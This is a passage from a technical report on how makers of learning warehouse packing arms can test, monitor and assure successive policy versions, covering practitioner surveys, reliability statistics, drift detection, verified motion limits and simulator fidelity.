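Makers usually compromise by saving video only when something goes wrong. If an arm makes 600 picks an hour and fails at 1% of them, saving 30 seconds for each failure reduces the fleet's video to 10.8 TB a month. But a maker that deletes the successful picks has no recordings for checking a new version for regressions. It also loses any near misses that no sensor flagged and the examples of normal work that would help detect drift.

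Keeping a random 1% of the remaining video would add only about 2 TB a month and preserve examples of common situations, but it would lose most examples of rare ones. A situation that arises 20 times a month would appear in the sample once every five months on average.

Replay also can't show what would have happened if the robot had moved differently, however much data the maker stores. Suppose the old policy moved the arm right to reach a carton, and the new one moves it left. The recorded images still show the arm moving right, so after the first moments they no longer match what the arm would see. An engineer can use replay to check whether a new perception model finds the carton, or what a new policy would do first, but not whether the whole grasp would succeed.

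### Fleet management and version control

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 robots that lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break. One component, HotSwarm, was designed to confine each fault to the robots it affected so that the others could keep learning. Operators gave no demonstrations or corrections, but they monitored safety, reset the scenes and labelled the outcome of each attempt. The packing arms would make 14.4 million picks a month at 600 an hour each. People could not label all of them, so software would have to judge most of the outcomes, and the maker would have to test that software too.

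Haddadin and colleagues run three robot training areas in Abu Dhabi, with dashboards for the robots and the flow of data. These laboratories produce training data, and the researchers still plan controlled tests of how much the robots gain from it. The research agenda *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) reports that commercial operators of such robots often use automated builds and remote updates, but "in a fragmented manner", and that an end-to-end process for building, qualifying and releasing updates remains an open challenge.

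The maker can track versions with tools from ordinary machine learning. MLflow stores trained models under version numbers with the settings used to train them, and DVC tracks versions of large data files. Mender, an open-source updater for connected devices, can return a device to its previous software if an update fails. None of these tools is specific to robots, and none links a model to the condition of the robot's parts, such as a gearbox.

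*RoboLineage* (2026) presents a system that tracks robot data from one policy to the next. Its rules separate the opinion that a recording could be useful for training from the decision to train on it. If images are missing, the reviewing program must report insufficient evidence. An investigator could use this history to trace a bad grasp back to the recordings that contributed to it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) applies versioning and rollback to a robot's individual skills.

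The software that builds a robot's programs changes too. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, chief product officer at Solid Sands, warns that a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can alter numerical results without programmers noticing. He recommends retesting compilers and code libraries whenever they change. His company sells test suites for this purpose, which cover C and C++ tools but not learned policies.

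Some tools are also discontinued while the robots that depend on them are still in use. Amazon's RoboMaker combined simulation with fleet management, but Amazon ended support for it in September 2025. A maker that sold arms in early 2021 and relied on RoboMaker would have had to replace the software within the arms' five-year life.

The table shows how well these tools meet the needs of a lifetime toolchain. "Full" means a tool does the job largely as supplied, and "partial" means the maker must add substantial work of its own. ROSRV and ROSMonitoring, which Caldas and colleagues list among their examples, check messages between ROS nodes against rules an engineer wrote.

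| Needed function | Closest existing tools | Coverage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating one fixed version | Gazebo, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim | Full | Evidence of accuracy for the particular robot and task |
| Lifetime simulation | The same simulators | None | Wear, retraining and new packaging in one run |
| Runtime monitoring | ROSRV, ROSMonitoring | Partial | Rules for the correct behaviour of a learned policy |
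| Drift detection | Fleet dashboards, rosbag | Partial | Normal values for each arm, and a way to separate wear from new packaging |
| Update testing | Simulators, replay, *AutoEval* | Partial | Recordings of past successes, and tests on worn arms |
| Restoring earlier software | Mender, MLflow | Full | Proof that the old version still suits the arm |
| Restoring the whole machine | No tool | None | Software cannot undo wear |
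| Linking behaviour to a version | DVC, *RoboLineage* | Partial | Calibration, gearbox hours and packaging in the same record |

### What robot developers report

The best-known studies of how engineers test robots date from 2020 and 2021. For the earlier one, *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems*, Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions for 30 to 60 minutes each. After excluding two whose work turned out not to concern robotics, they identified 12 testing practices and 9 challenges.

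The participants mostly tested on real robots. One did so once or twice a week, and two others spent a week or two in the field after each development cycle. Only one mentioned using simulation for automated tests. Five said simulation was not accurate enough and that only tests on the real robot were adequate. A manager at a start-up that made cleaning robots found it cheaper to pay an intern to test by hand than to build a vision system that could score the tests automatically.

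Scoring was difficult in any case, because a program needs a rule for deciding whether the robot behaved correctly. Engineers call this the oracle problem. For example, someone has to decide whether it is a failure when a robot stops 5 cm from its target or an arm packs a carton at a slight angle.

For a larger study, *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020) ran an online survey in November 2019. Of the 151 people who took it, 82 completed it. The published version, *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, reports that 84% of the 82, or 69 people, had used simulation for testing. Of these, 42 had tried to automate such tests, and 33 of the 42 had difficulties.

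One respondent had to connect a physical display to a server before the simulator would run, though current versions of Gazebo and Isaac Sim work without one. Other difficulties matter more for a robot that keeps changing. Respondents found long simulations too demanding to be practical, and one could not speed up the simulated clock without making the physics unstable. Several also complained that the same starting conditions produced different results. If an unchanged policy scores 94% on Monday and 97% on Tuesday, an engineer can conclude little from a new version's 95%.

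A tool for linking a robot's behaviour to its versions can work and still produce a patchy record if engineers find it too slow to use regularly. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) covers ten months of tests on a disinfection robot made by Kelo, a start-up with 20 software developers. The researchers interviewed three of the developers and examined the company's test files. The engineers recorded only the ROS topics relevant to each test. Kelo had also built a program to link requirements, risk analysis, faults and test runs in a record much like the one the warehouse would need, but the engineers used it only occasionally because annotating every run took too long. The researchers had 46 reports from this program and a list of 1,656 log files, although one report could cover several runs.

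Later research shows similar weaknesses, though the newer evidence is limited. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of published work on robot testing, found that most of it covers whole-system tests late in development, and that testing is often ad hoc. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports a trial at ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots. The trial tested navigation software in simulated scenes with boxes, cylinders and corridors. Eight engineers gave feedback, and they were well qualified to judge the method, but they all worked for ANYbotics.

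*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked developers, among other things, how they monitored autonomous components at runtime. It uses answers from 110 of the 129 respondents. Although the paper is recent, the answers were collected between April and June 2019, before most of today's learned robot policies existed. The researchers are repeating the survey.

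### How far the surveys can be trusted

People with strong views about testing are more likely to answer a survey about it. All 82 respondents in the simulator survey had used a simulator, and 79% had worked in academia at some point. Another 69 people did not finish the survey, so the share of all 151 who tested in simulation could be anywhere from 46%, if none of those 69 did, to 91%, if all of them did.

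Direct invitations do not solve this problem. To check their 20 guidelines for testing ROS robots, Caldas and colleagues collected 306 contacts from papers and 772 from code repositories, and invited 67 experts they had met. They also advertised on a forum for ROS users. They received 55 answers, some possibly through the forum, so at most about 5% of the direct contacts responded. The forum post drew 60 clicks on the questionnaire for developers and 8 on the one for quality-assurance teams, whose daily work is testing.

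Experience can also mislead respondents. One practitioner in the 2020 interviews thought simulation was unlikely to reveal the faults found in the field, but the interviewers cite research suggesting that engineers could have reproduced many real faults in a simulator.

The most important limit of these surveys is that their questions don't measure how many injuries a better tool would have prevented. Engineers can reliably report that a simulator crashed or that annotation took too long, which explains why they avoid a tool. But a team that doesn't use simulation might still make safe robots by testing thoroughly on real ones. Measuring a tool's benefit would require comparing accidents or serious faults between makers with and without it, and none of these surveys did so.

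### A test engineer's account from 2026

Atharv Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, gives a more recent view from inside the industry. He tests hardware and software for humanoids at Figure AI, but writes in his own name. He sorts robots into five levels by how they are controlled:

- Level 0: a person operates the robot remotely.
- Level 1: the robot imitates recorded demonstrations.
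- Level 2: it notices when it is uncertain, pauses and learns from a person's correction.
- Level 3: it learns by trial and error and labels its own successes and failures.
- Level 4: it learns by reinforcement, with full autonomy.

Kolhar calls the testing tools mature only at Levels 0 and 1. At Level 2, engineers have to test whether the robot recognises its own uncertainty and whether each correction changes the policy safely. At Level 3, they have to test the learning process as well as the current policy. At Level 4, the robot has too many possible behaviours to list as test cases, so he recommends large numbers of randomised simulations, a deliberate search for difficult conditions, and formal limits on what the policy may ever do. If robots share what they learn, he also recommends testing the step that combines their updates, because one corrupted robot could affect the whole fleet.

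Yu described the problem as a tooling gap. Kolhar partly disagrees. He thinks the hardest part of Level 3 "isn't the tooling" but agreeing on what counts as safe exploration. In the warehouse, for example, the maker would have to decide whether an arm that is trying out new grasps may drop cartons, or move at full speed when nobody is nearby. An engineer needs that decision before setting up a test in a simulator, and can't get it from the simulator itself.

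The packing arms do not fit neatly on his scale, which describes how a robot learns and leaves out wear. If the maker trains each monthly policy on demonstrations and then freezes it, the arms belong at Level 1, where he considers the tools mature. But he says robots at this level struggle when conditions drift slightly from their training data, as when an object lies at an unfamiliar angle. The tools may therefore be mature for testing one version under known conditions but inadequate for five years of updates and new packaging.

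He also criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a common method of risk analysis in which engineers often multiply three scores, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect then gets $10 \times 1 \times 1 = 10$, the same score as a trivial failure that is rare and hard to detect ($1 \times 1 \times 10$). An engineer who ranks failures by this number alone would treat the two as equal.

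Kolhar presents no survey or test data, and his article has at least one error: it says ISO 25785-1 was published in May 2025, when ISO was still drafting it. His judgement of testing deserves more weight, since testing is his daily work. Others in the industry also want longer-term evaluation. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) includes evaluation of the full lifecycle among its recommendations from a panel at a congress of vehicle engineers.

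### Attempts to build a whole toolchain

Several publicly funded programmes have tried to bring these tools together. IVVES, a European project that ran from October 2019 to December 2022, aimed to verify and validate "evolving systems", including machine-learning components that adapt to new conditions. According to ITEA's *Industrial-grade verification and validation of evolving systems*, a summary from the network that supported the project, IVVES produced 18 tools, most of them open source. They include a program that uses the sound of machines to predict when parts need replacing, software that detects unreliable tests, and a standard format for documenting models.

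ITEA says that tests ran more than 30% faster and covered over 120% more, against targets of 20% and 90%, but the summary gives no baseline for either figure. The named applications are in medical imaging, trains, banking and cyber security. None involves a robot, although ABB, which makes industrial robots, was a partner. Philips obtained US clearance for its scanner software, and Alstom expected its train diagnostics to be close to full deployment within three years. ITEA deferred self-learning tools in regulated settings to the long term.

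DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to provide continual assurance for machines with learned components. In one project, researchers from Berkeley and Boeing studied a neural network used to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They used Scenic to vary conditions in a flight simulator, found cases in which the aircraft strayed, and retrained the network on better data. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built a more complete toolchain, which linked design, training, testing and safety arguments, and applied it to an underwater vehicle. People outside the programme have since used Scenic, but it is less clear whether any robot maker uses the whole Vanderbilt toolchain.

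The European project FOCETA, which began in 2020, combined checks during design with monitoring during use, so that engineers could use evidence from a working system when designing its next version. Its case studies were urban driving and medical devices. It is unclear whether any company has adopted the combined method for robots.

RoboSAPIENS, a European project that started in 2024, is the closest match to the warehouse case. Its software runs in a loop that monitors the robot, analyses a change, plans a response, and carries out the response only after checking that it is safe. For trials, the partners chose a robot that takes products apart, a group of warehouse robots, an autonomous ship, and robots working near people. The project was due to run for three years, less than the working life of the packing arms.

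## How much evidence a changing machine needs

Even with better tools, the maker of the 50 arms would still need to know how many hours a version must run without a dangerous failure before anyone should trust it. For the rarest failures, the required hours exceed the fleet's working life. After every update, the maker would also need to know whether the hours on the old version still count.

### Counting clean hours

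Suppose that a dangerous failure, such as an arm swinging into a walkway at full speed, happens at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If the rate is constant and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, an engineer needs a run so long that an arm failing at rate $\lambda$ would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

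$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours, the maker needs 30,000 hours without a failure. The fleet logs about 24,000 hours a month, so this takes about five weeks, and by then the maker has sent out the next version. One month without a failure shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 8,000 hours. If one failure occurs during the run, the hours needed to show a rate below $\lambda$ rise from $3/\lambda$ to about $4.7/\lambda$, which is 47,000 hours in this case.

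Showing that a stop function fails at most once per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure. The fleet would need 125 months to accumulate those hours, but it works for only 60. This target is at the least demanding end of performance level d.

The formula also assumes that hours of operation are independent, but the warehouse's are not, because all fifty arms share the same software, lighting and suppliers. If a shipment of glossy film confuses the policy, every arm meets it in the same week, and the clean hours from the month before contain no information about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how such doubts affect confidence in a self-driving car's safety monitor. When an assessor was not certain that the monitor's decisions were independent, worst-case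 confidence at first rose with more clean decisions, then fell, eventually towards zero. A long spell of easy conditions can produce a clean record even for an unreliable monitor.

The failure rate also changes over time, because gearboxes wear. The formula counts only recognised failures, so if the arms' software detects half of all failures, the maker needs twice as many hours.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out these limits for aircraft and other critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate, and they noted that a changing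 rate requires even more testing because testers have to estimate it separately for each age of the system.

Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the first six bugs in one experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the same target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because testers tend to find the common faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. In the testing of one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A policy that learns from its own mistakes would probably follow the same pattern, since it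 gets few examples of its rarest mistakes. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much worse it may be than the one repaired.

They also derived a rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After $t_0$ clean hours, the chance of another $t$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After one clean month, the first version of the packing policy has an even chance of another clean month. Its chance of staying clean for all 59 remaining months is 1 in 60, even if the arms and cartons don't change.

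According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508 highly recommend statistical testing for the most critical software but concede that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what engineers can show. They said it depends on the system, the claim and the money available for tests. They added that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible. The doubt then is whether the simulated test is faithful and whether the program that scores it is correct.

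### When old evidence counts for a new version

IEC 61508 allows "proven in use" arguments, in which a company relies on a product's past operation. Even the standard's lowest safety integrity level requires fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes $4.6/\lambda$ hours without a dangerous failure, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate limit. That is 460,000 hours, or 19 months for the fleet. The maker can never reach this total if the count restarts with every monthly update. If hours on all versions count equally, the maker reaches it in the second year but still knows little about the version now running.

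Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise this all-or-nothing habit because full reuse can make an assessor overconfident and a fresh start wastes useful evidence. They use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor writes down a complete set of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Few assessors hold beliefs that detailed. In the conservative version, they make only a few statements they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable prior that fits them.

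Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the case of an updated self-driving car, and their formula also fits the warehouse. Suppose the maker is 90% sure that the old policy fails dangerously at most once in a million hours ($\epsilon = 10^{-6}$). It is sure to a degree $\phi$ that the update makes the rate no worse. It wants 95% confidence that the new policy fails less than once in 10,000 hours ($p = 10^{-4}$). The least favourable beliefs then contain only three possibilities:

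- Both versions are good and fail at rate $\epsilon$, with probability $\phi - 0.1$.
- Both are bad and fail at rate $p$, with probability 0.1.
- The old version is practically flawless and the new one fails at rate $p$, with probability $1 - \phi$.

After $n_A$ clean hours on the old version and $n_B$ on the new one, the confidence in the new version is

$$C = \frac{(\phi - 0.1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\phi - 0.1)\,e^{-\epsilon(n_A+n_B)} + 0.1\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)} + (1-\phi)\,e^{-p n_B}}$$

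If the old version has just finished a clean month of 24,000 hours, the maker needs the following from the new one:

| Belief that the update is no worse | Clean hours needed on the new version | Days of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 3,050 | 4 |
| 90% | 9,900 | 12 |
| 80% | 17,800 | 22 |

The operating record is the same in every row, so the belief about the update determines whether the maker has to test for three weeks or not at all. The old version's hours make it unlikely that both versions are bad, but only hours on the new version can reduce the possibility that a good policy was followed by a bad one. At 80% belief, a full clean year on the old version would slightly raise the requirement, to about 20,000 hours, because such a long record makes a flawless old version more plausible relative to a merely good one.

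For cars, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the original had driven 69 million miles without a death and that the target was to be as safe as human drivers. A new version needed no further miles if the assessor was certain it was no worse than the original, about 19 million if the assessor was 99% sure, and about 170 million if 80% sure. The original had needed only 69 million because the assessor was already 90% sure that it was far safer than the target. Ignoring the old car and starting again would therefore take fewer miles than the 170 million if the assessor held an equally strong belief about the new version, but there may be no grounds for one.

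A 99% belief that the next update will be harmless is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the maker's record of past updates. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, an observer with no initial opinion who has seen $n$ successes in $n$ attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Twelve harmless updates in a row give 93%, and all sixty give 98.4%. Reaching 99% would take 98 updates, or more than eight years of monthly releases. The maker would also have to know that each earlier update was harmless, which requires the evidence the maker is trying to avoid collecting.

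Similarity between versions might justify a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Retraining makes similarity even harder to judge because it can change the whole network. An engineer could compare the two policies directly with a sequential test, which adds trials until one policy is clearly better, but this also requires new trials.

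Changed surroundings are sometimes easier to judge. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues considered a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving. They assumed that difficult scenes made up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they set their confidence that summer was no worse at 90%. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The warehouse moves from easier conditions to harder ones, from matt cardboard to film that reflects the lights, so the maker has no such reason to expect the new conditions to be as safe. The fleet also gets new software at the same time as the new packaging, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work.

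Prior belief doesn't make the hardest target practical either. If the target is 1 failure in a million hours and the engineering goal is also a hundred times stricter, every number of hours in this example grows a hundredfold. At 95% belief, the maker would need 2.4 million failure-free hours on the old version, then another 305,000 on the new one.

### Detecting a fall in performance

Dropped cartons are far more common than dangerous failures, so a fleet gathers evidence about them quickly. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test uses them to detect drift. It keeps a running score for each arm, raising the score after a drop and lowering it a little after a success.

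Suppose a healthy arm succeeds in 95% of its picks and the maker wants to know if this drops to 90%. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the lower success rate:

$$\ell_n = \begin{cases} \ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693 & \text{after a failure} \\ \ln(0.90/0.95) = -0.054 & \text{after a success} \end{cases}$$

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_n \ge H$$

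The score never goes below zero, so a good month can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. For a healthy arm, the average change is −0.017 per pick and the score stays near zero. After the drop, it becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.693 - 0.90 \times 0.054 \approx +0.0207$$

and the score climbs until it reaches the threshold $H$.

A higher threshold $H$ produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. False alarms are at least $e^H$ picks apart on average, so $H = \ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$ guarantees an average of no more than one per 10,000 picks. The delay is then about $9.21 / 0.0207$, or roughly 450 labelled picks. This guarantee is cautious, and if engineers instead tune the threshold until false alarms average exactly one per 10,000 picks, the threshold is near 5 and the delay falls to about 200 labelled picks.

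One false alarm per 10,000 picks is too many for the warehouse. Each of the fifty arms makes 9,600 picks a day, so the fleet could produce almost 50 false alarms daily. To guarantee no more than one a month across the fleet, the maker needs $H = 16.5$, which increases the delay to about 800 picks, or only 80 minutes of one arm's work. The delay grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the interval between false alarms.

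Smaller declines take much longer to detect. A fall from 95% to 94% needs about 1,600 labelled picks, even with the threshold tuned to one false alarm per 10,000. Dangerous failures are so rare that they give the test little data. If their rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 hours, the whole fleet would have about five a month instead of two or three, but five can also occur in a month by chance when the rate hasn't changed.

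### Labels and what to do without them

The 80-minute figure is based on knowing at once whether each pick succeeded. If people label a random 1% of picks, they must label 144,000 picks a month across the fleet, which takes 400 hours at ten seconds each. It then takes about six days to get enough labels from one arm to raise an alarm, with the threshold again set for one false alarm a month.

Some businesses get labels from their normal operations, without extra labelling work. Behdin and colleagues cite ride-sharing companies, which can track completed rides, and makers of coding assistants, which can count the suggestions that programmers accept. Lyft, a ride-sharing company, used such feedback to let its matching algorithm keep learning in service, though its engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A warehouse gets some labels this way too.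 A force sensor in the gripper can register a dropped carton at once, but a crushed corner may go unnoticed until a customer complains three weeks later.

Safety decisions are harder to label than picks. If an arm stops because its scanner reported a person, and nobody is hurt, engineers cannot tell from the outcome whether the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in a simulation that also relies on guesses about how other people would have reacted.

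Salako and Muhammad also found that a log can mislead an assessor if it counts errors without recording their type. In one of their illustrations, a monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. An assessor who sees only the total cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They showed that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such counts can be dangerously optimistic.

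Without any labels, the maker can still monitor image brightness, the torque in each joint, the time per pick and the number of retries. It can run a CUSUM on any of these signals, but an alarm shows only that something has changed, not that performance has fallen. Glossy film may alter every image without causing more drops, and a slightly bent gripper finger may cause many drops with almost no change in the images. Conformal calibration, which sets alarm thresholds from a sample of earlier runs, limits false alarms but does not provide the missing outcome labels.

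Software can judge every pick from camera images, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the successes. When the true failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, the share of flagged picks rises from 6.4% to 10.8%. At the cautious threshold for one false alarm per 10,000 picks, a CUSUM on the flags takes about 680 picks to detect the change, compared with 450 for perfect labels on every pick. The robot makes 680 picks in little more than an hour, so detection is much faster than with perfect human labels on 1% of picks.

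The danger is that whatever confuses the policy can confuse the judge as well. If reflections from the film double the failure rate and also make the software miss more than half of the failures, so that it catches only 45%, the share of flagged picks becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.45 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 6.3\%$$

which is almost the same as before. The chart stays flat while the arm drops twice as many cartons. To catch this, people must keep labelling a small random sample, including picks that the software called successes.

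### What engineers can prove

Because collecting evidence takes so long, it would be convenient to prove in advance that a change is safe. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the purest version of this idea in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

For a packing arm, such a proof would need a precise definition of "better" that covers dropped cartons, speed and injuries. It would also need a mathematical model of the film, the gripper, the gearbox and the people nearby, and a way to reason about a network with perhaps billions of numbers. Even then, a change could be better on average and still remove a rare skill that somebody's safety depends on.

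Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof applies to a formal description that may not match the real product and its environment. They consider the mismatch more fundamental because better proof tools don't remove it. A bridge designer can cover such uncertainty by using thicker steel, but software has no obvious equivalent. Writing again in 2011, they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

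Nguyen and colleagues propose a more modest series of checks on each update. The change must be small, pass a test in a simulator or world model, preserve a protected list of safety skills, and fit what the operator wants. People must also be able to pause and reverse the process. They know of no humanoid system that enforces the rule about protected skills. The checks are not proofs, because the simulated test depends on an up-to-date description of the robot's body.

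### A verified limit on motion

Engineers can prove much more about a small, fixed program that sits between the policy and the motors. One common design uses a control barrier function, a formula $b(x)$ that is positive while the robot's state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The program permits a command $u$ only if

$$\dot{b}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ would change and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the arm gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go any further. If the policy's command breaks this rule, the program substitutes the nearest command that obeys it.

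For an arm moving towards a walkway, the calculation is much like that for a car's braking distance. An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² and is 0.4 m from the boundary may move at up to

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 0.4} = 2\ \text{m/s}$$

if it reacts instantly. A proof that the program enforces this speed says nothing about how the policy works, so it is as valid for the sixtieth version as for the first. It even covers a policy that learns on the arm itself, as long as the policy can't change the program or send commands around it.

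The proof depends on the brakes. If wear reduces braking to 4 m/s², an arm at 2 m/s needs 0.5 m to stop and crosses the boundary by 10 cm, even though the program does exactly what engineers proved it would. The maker therefore has to measure stopping distances regularly or build in a margin for wear. The guarantee also fails if a sensor gives the wrong position for the arm or the person.

Some methods that Nguyen and colleagues review are weaker than a fixed outer limit. In one, a humanoid learned to respect barriers during training and then ran without a separate filter, so the protection is part of the policy and an update could remove it. Another relaxes the constraints when they conflict and keeps the violations as small as it can. A third learns the safe region from data and revises it as the robot works. This suits a robot whose body changes, but the limit is then a learned component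 that needs evidence.

Even a perfect limit on motion leaves many harms possible. An arm can stay inside its boundary and still drop a heavy carton on someone's foot, crush a container of solvent, or build a stack that falls over an hour later.

### Whether outer limits make behavioural evidence unnecessary

A maker might reply that the long calculations don't matter if a simple, verified safety system can always override the learned one. Zhao and colleagues make a version of this argument for cars. A safety subsystem without machine learning could make the whole car much safer than its learned core, and the car's overall failure rate could then stay roughly constant while the core keeps changing.

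A simple model shows how far this goes. Let $D$ be the number of dangerous commands the policy issues per hour, $q$ the chance that the limiter fails to stop one, and $u$ the hourly rate of harms that the limiter was never meant to prevent. The total rate of harm is

$$\lambda = Dq + u$$

Suppose the policy issues one dangerous command every 100 hours and the limiter misses one in 10,000. Then $Dq$ is one per million hours, the target that would take 125 months to confirm by watching the fleet. The maker can instead check the two factors separately. The fleet produces about 240 dangerous commands a month, so the limiter's log gives a good estimate of $D$ within weeks. Checking $q$ takes about $3/q$ test commands without a miss, which is 30,000 here. An automatic rig that sends one every ten seconds finishes in 83 hours. The reply is therefore largely right for harms that come from crossing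 the boundary, and the check takes weeks instead of 125 months.

But the policy still affects both factors. An update that makes the arm reach towards the walkway ten times as often raises $Dq$ tenfold, even with the limiter unchanged. The maker could see this by checking the log, but a change in $q$ is harder to see. Zhao and colleagues call the constant rate only a first approximation, because a changed core gives the safety subsystem a different set of failures to handle. If the new policy tends to approach from a side where a stack of cartons blocks the scanner, the limiter will miss more than one command in 10,000, and the 30,000 tests done for the old policy won't reveal it.

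The limiter does not reduce $u$, so proving by observation that $u$ is below one in a million still takes 3 million hours. Whether this matters depends mostly on the warehouse layout. Behind a fence that nobody passes while the arms are running, a dropped carton breaks its contents but hurts no one, so the maker can argue that $u$ is small without observing the policy. If people pack orders beside the arms, every new version of the policy can change what falls, where it falls and how hard the gripper squeezes, and the limiter's log records none of this.

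## Whether simulators predict what real robots do

A new version of the policy's score in simulation helps the maker only if the real arms perform about as well. Researchers have compared simulated and real results for three kinds of simulator: physics built by hand, scenes reconstructed from video, and worlds generated by a learned model.

### Physics built by hand

Engineers can enter the shape, mass and friction of each object by hand in simulators such as MuJoCo and Isaac Sim. Li, Hsu and colleagues used this approach in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) to build SIMPLER, a set of scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. To make the simulated arm respond like the real one, they ran recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints until its gripper followed nearly the same path as the real gripper.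 They then placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied the textures of real objects onto them. The policy acts on the resulting images, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the score is the share of attempts that did.

Errors can enter at each step. Friction and centre of mass are hard to measure for every object. If the simulated cardboard has too much friction, a policy with a weak grip will pass the test but drop cartons in the warehouse. The photograph is also correct from only one viewpoint, so SIMPLER can't test policies that use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. RobotArena ∞, a later framework that also pastes in real backgrounds, can't test them either.

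### Scenes reconstructed from video

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, replaced the photograph with a three-dimensional reconstruction. They build a test scene as follows:

1. A person films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view that fixes the scale.
2. Software works out the camera's position in each frame and fits small coloured discs, called Gaussian splats, that together reproduce the video.
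3. The software also extracts solid surfaces, which Isaac Sim uses to calculate contact. The discs supply the images.
4. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a complete 3D object, including sides that the camera missed.
5. The user places the objects, estimates their masses and defines success.

This takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. The images are more realistic than SIMPLER's, but much of the physics is still guessed, because the contact settings are Isaac Sim's defaults. For example, a reconstructed carton can look right but have the wrong weight.

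Even so, Jain and colleagues found that appearance caused more error than physics. They combined real robot movements with simulated images and concluded that missing shadows and small differences in lighting changed how policies behaved. To compensate, they trained every policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes.

The extra training improved agreement, but the simulator then tests an altered copy of the policy. In the later conference version of *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues accept this as long as the same procedure produces every copy. The maker of the packing arms would have to repeat the training for all sixty versions. If the training happened to repair a fault in one version, the test would miss that fault even though the real arms still had it.

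### Worlds generated by a model

A learned world model is usually a video generator trained on recordings of robots, and it doesn't calculate forces. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a guide to building such models for testing, describes the procedure. The test starts with one real image and an instruction. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those images to choose its next action. At the end, a person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

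The world model learns the effects of friction and of the cartons from the recordings, so nobody has to measure or model them. But the video it generates can violate physics. For example, the gripper may close beside a carton, and the next image may show the carton in its grip. Because the policy acts on these images, one such error can change the rest of the run. The judge can also make mistakes.

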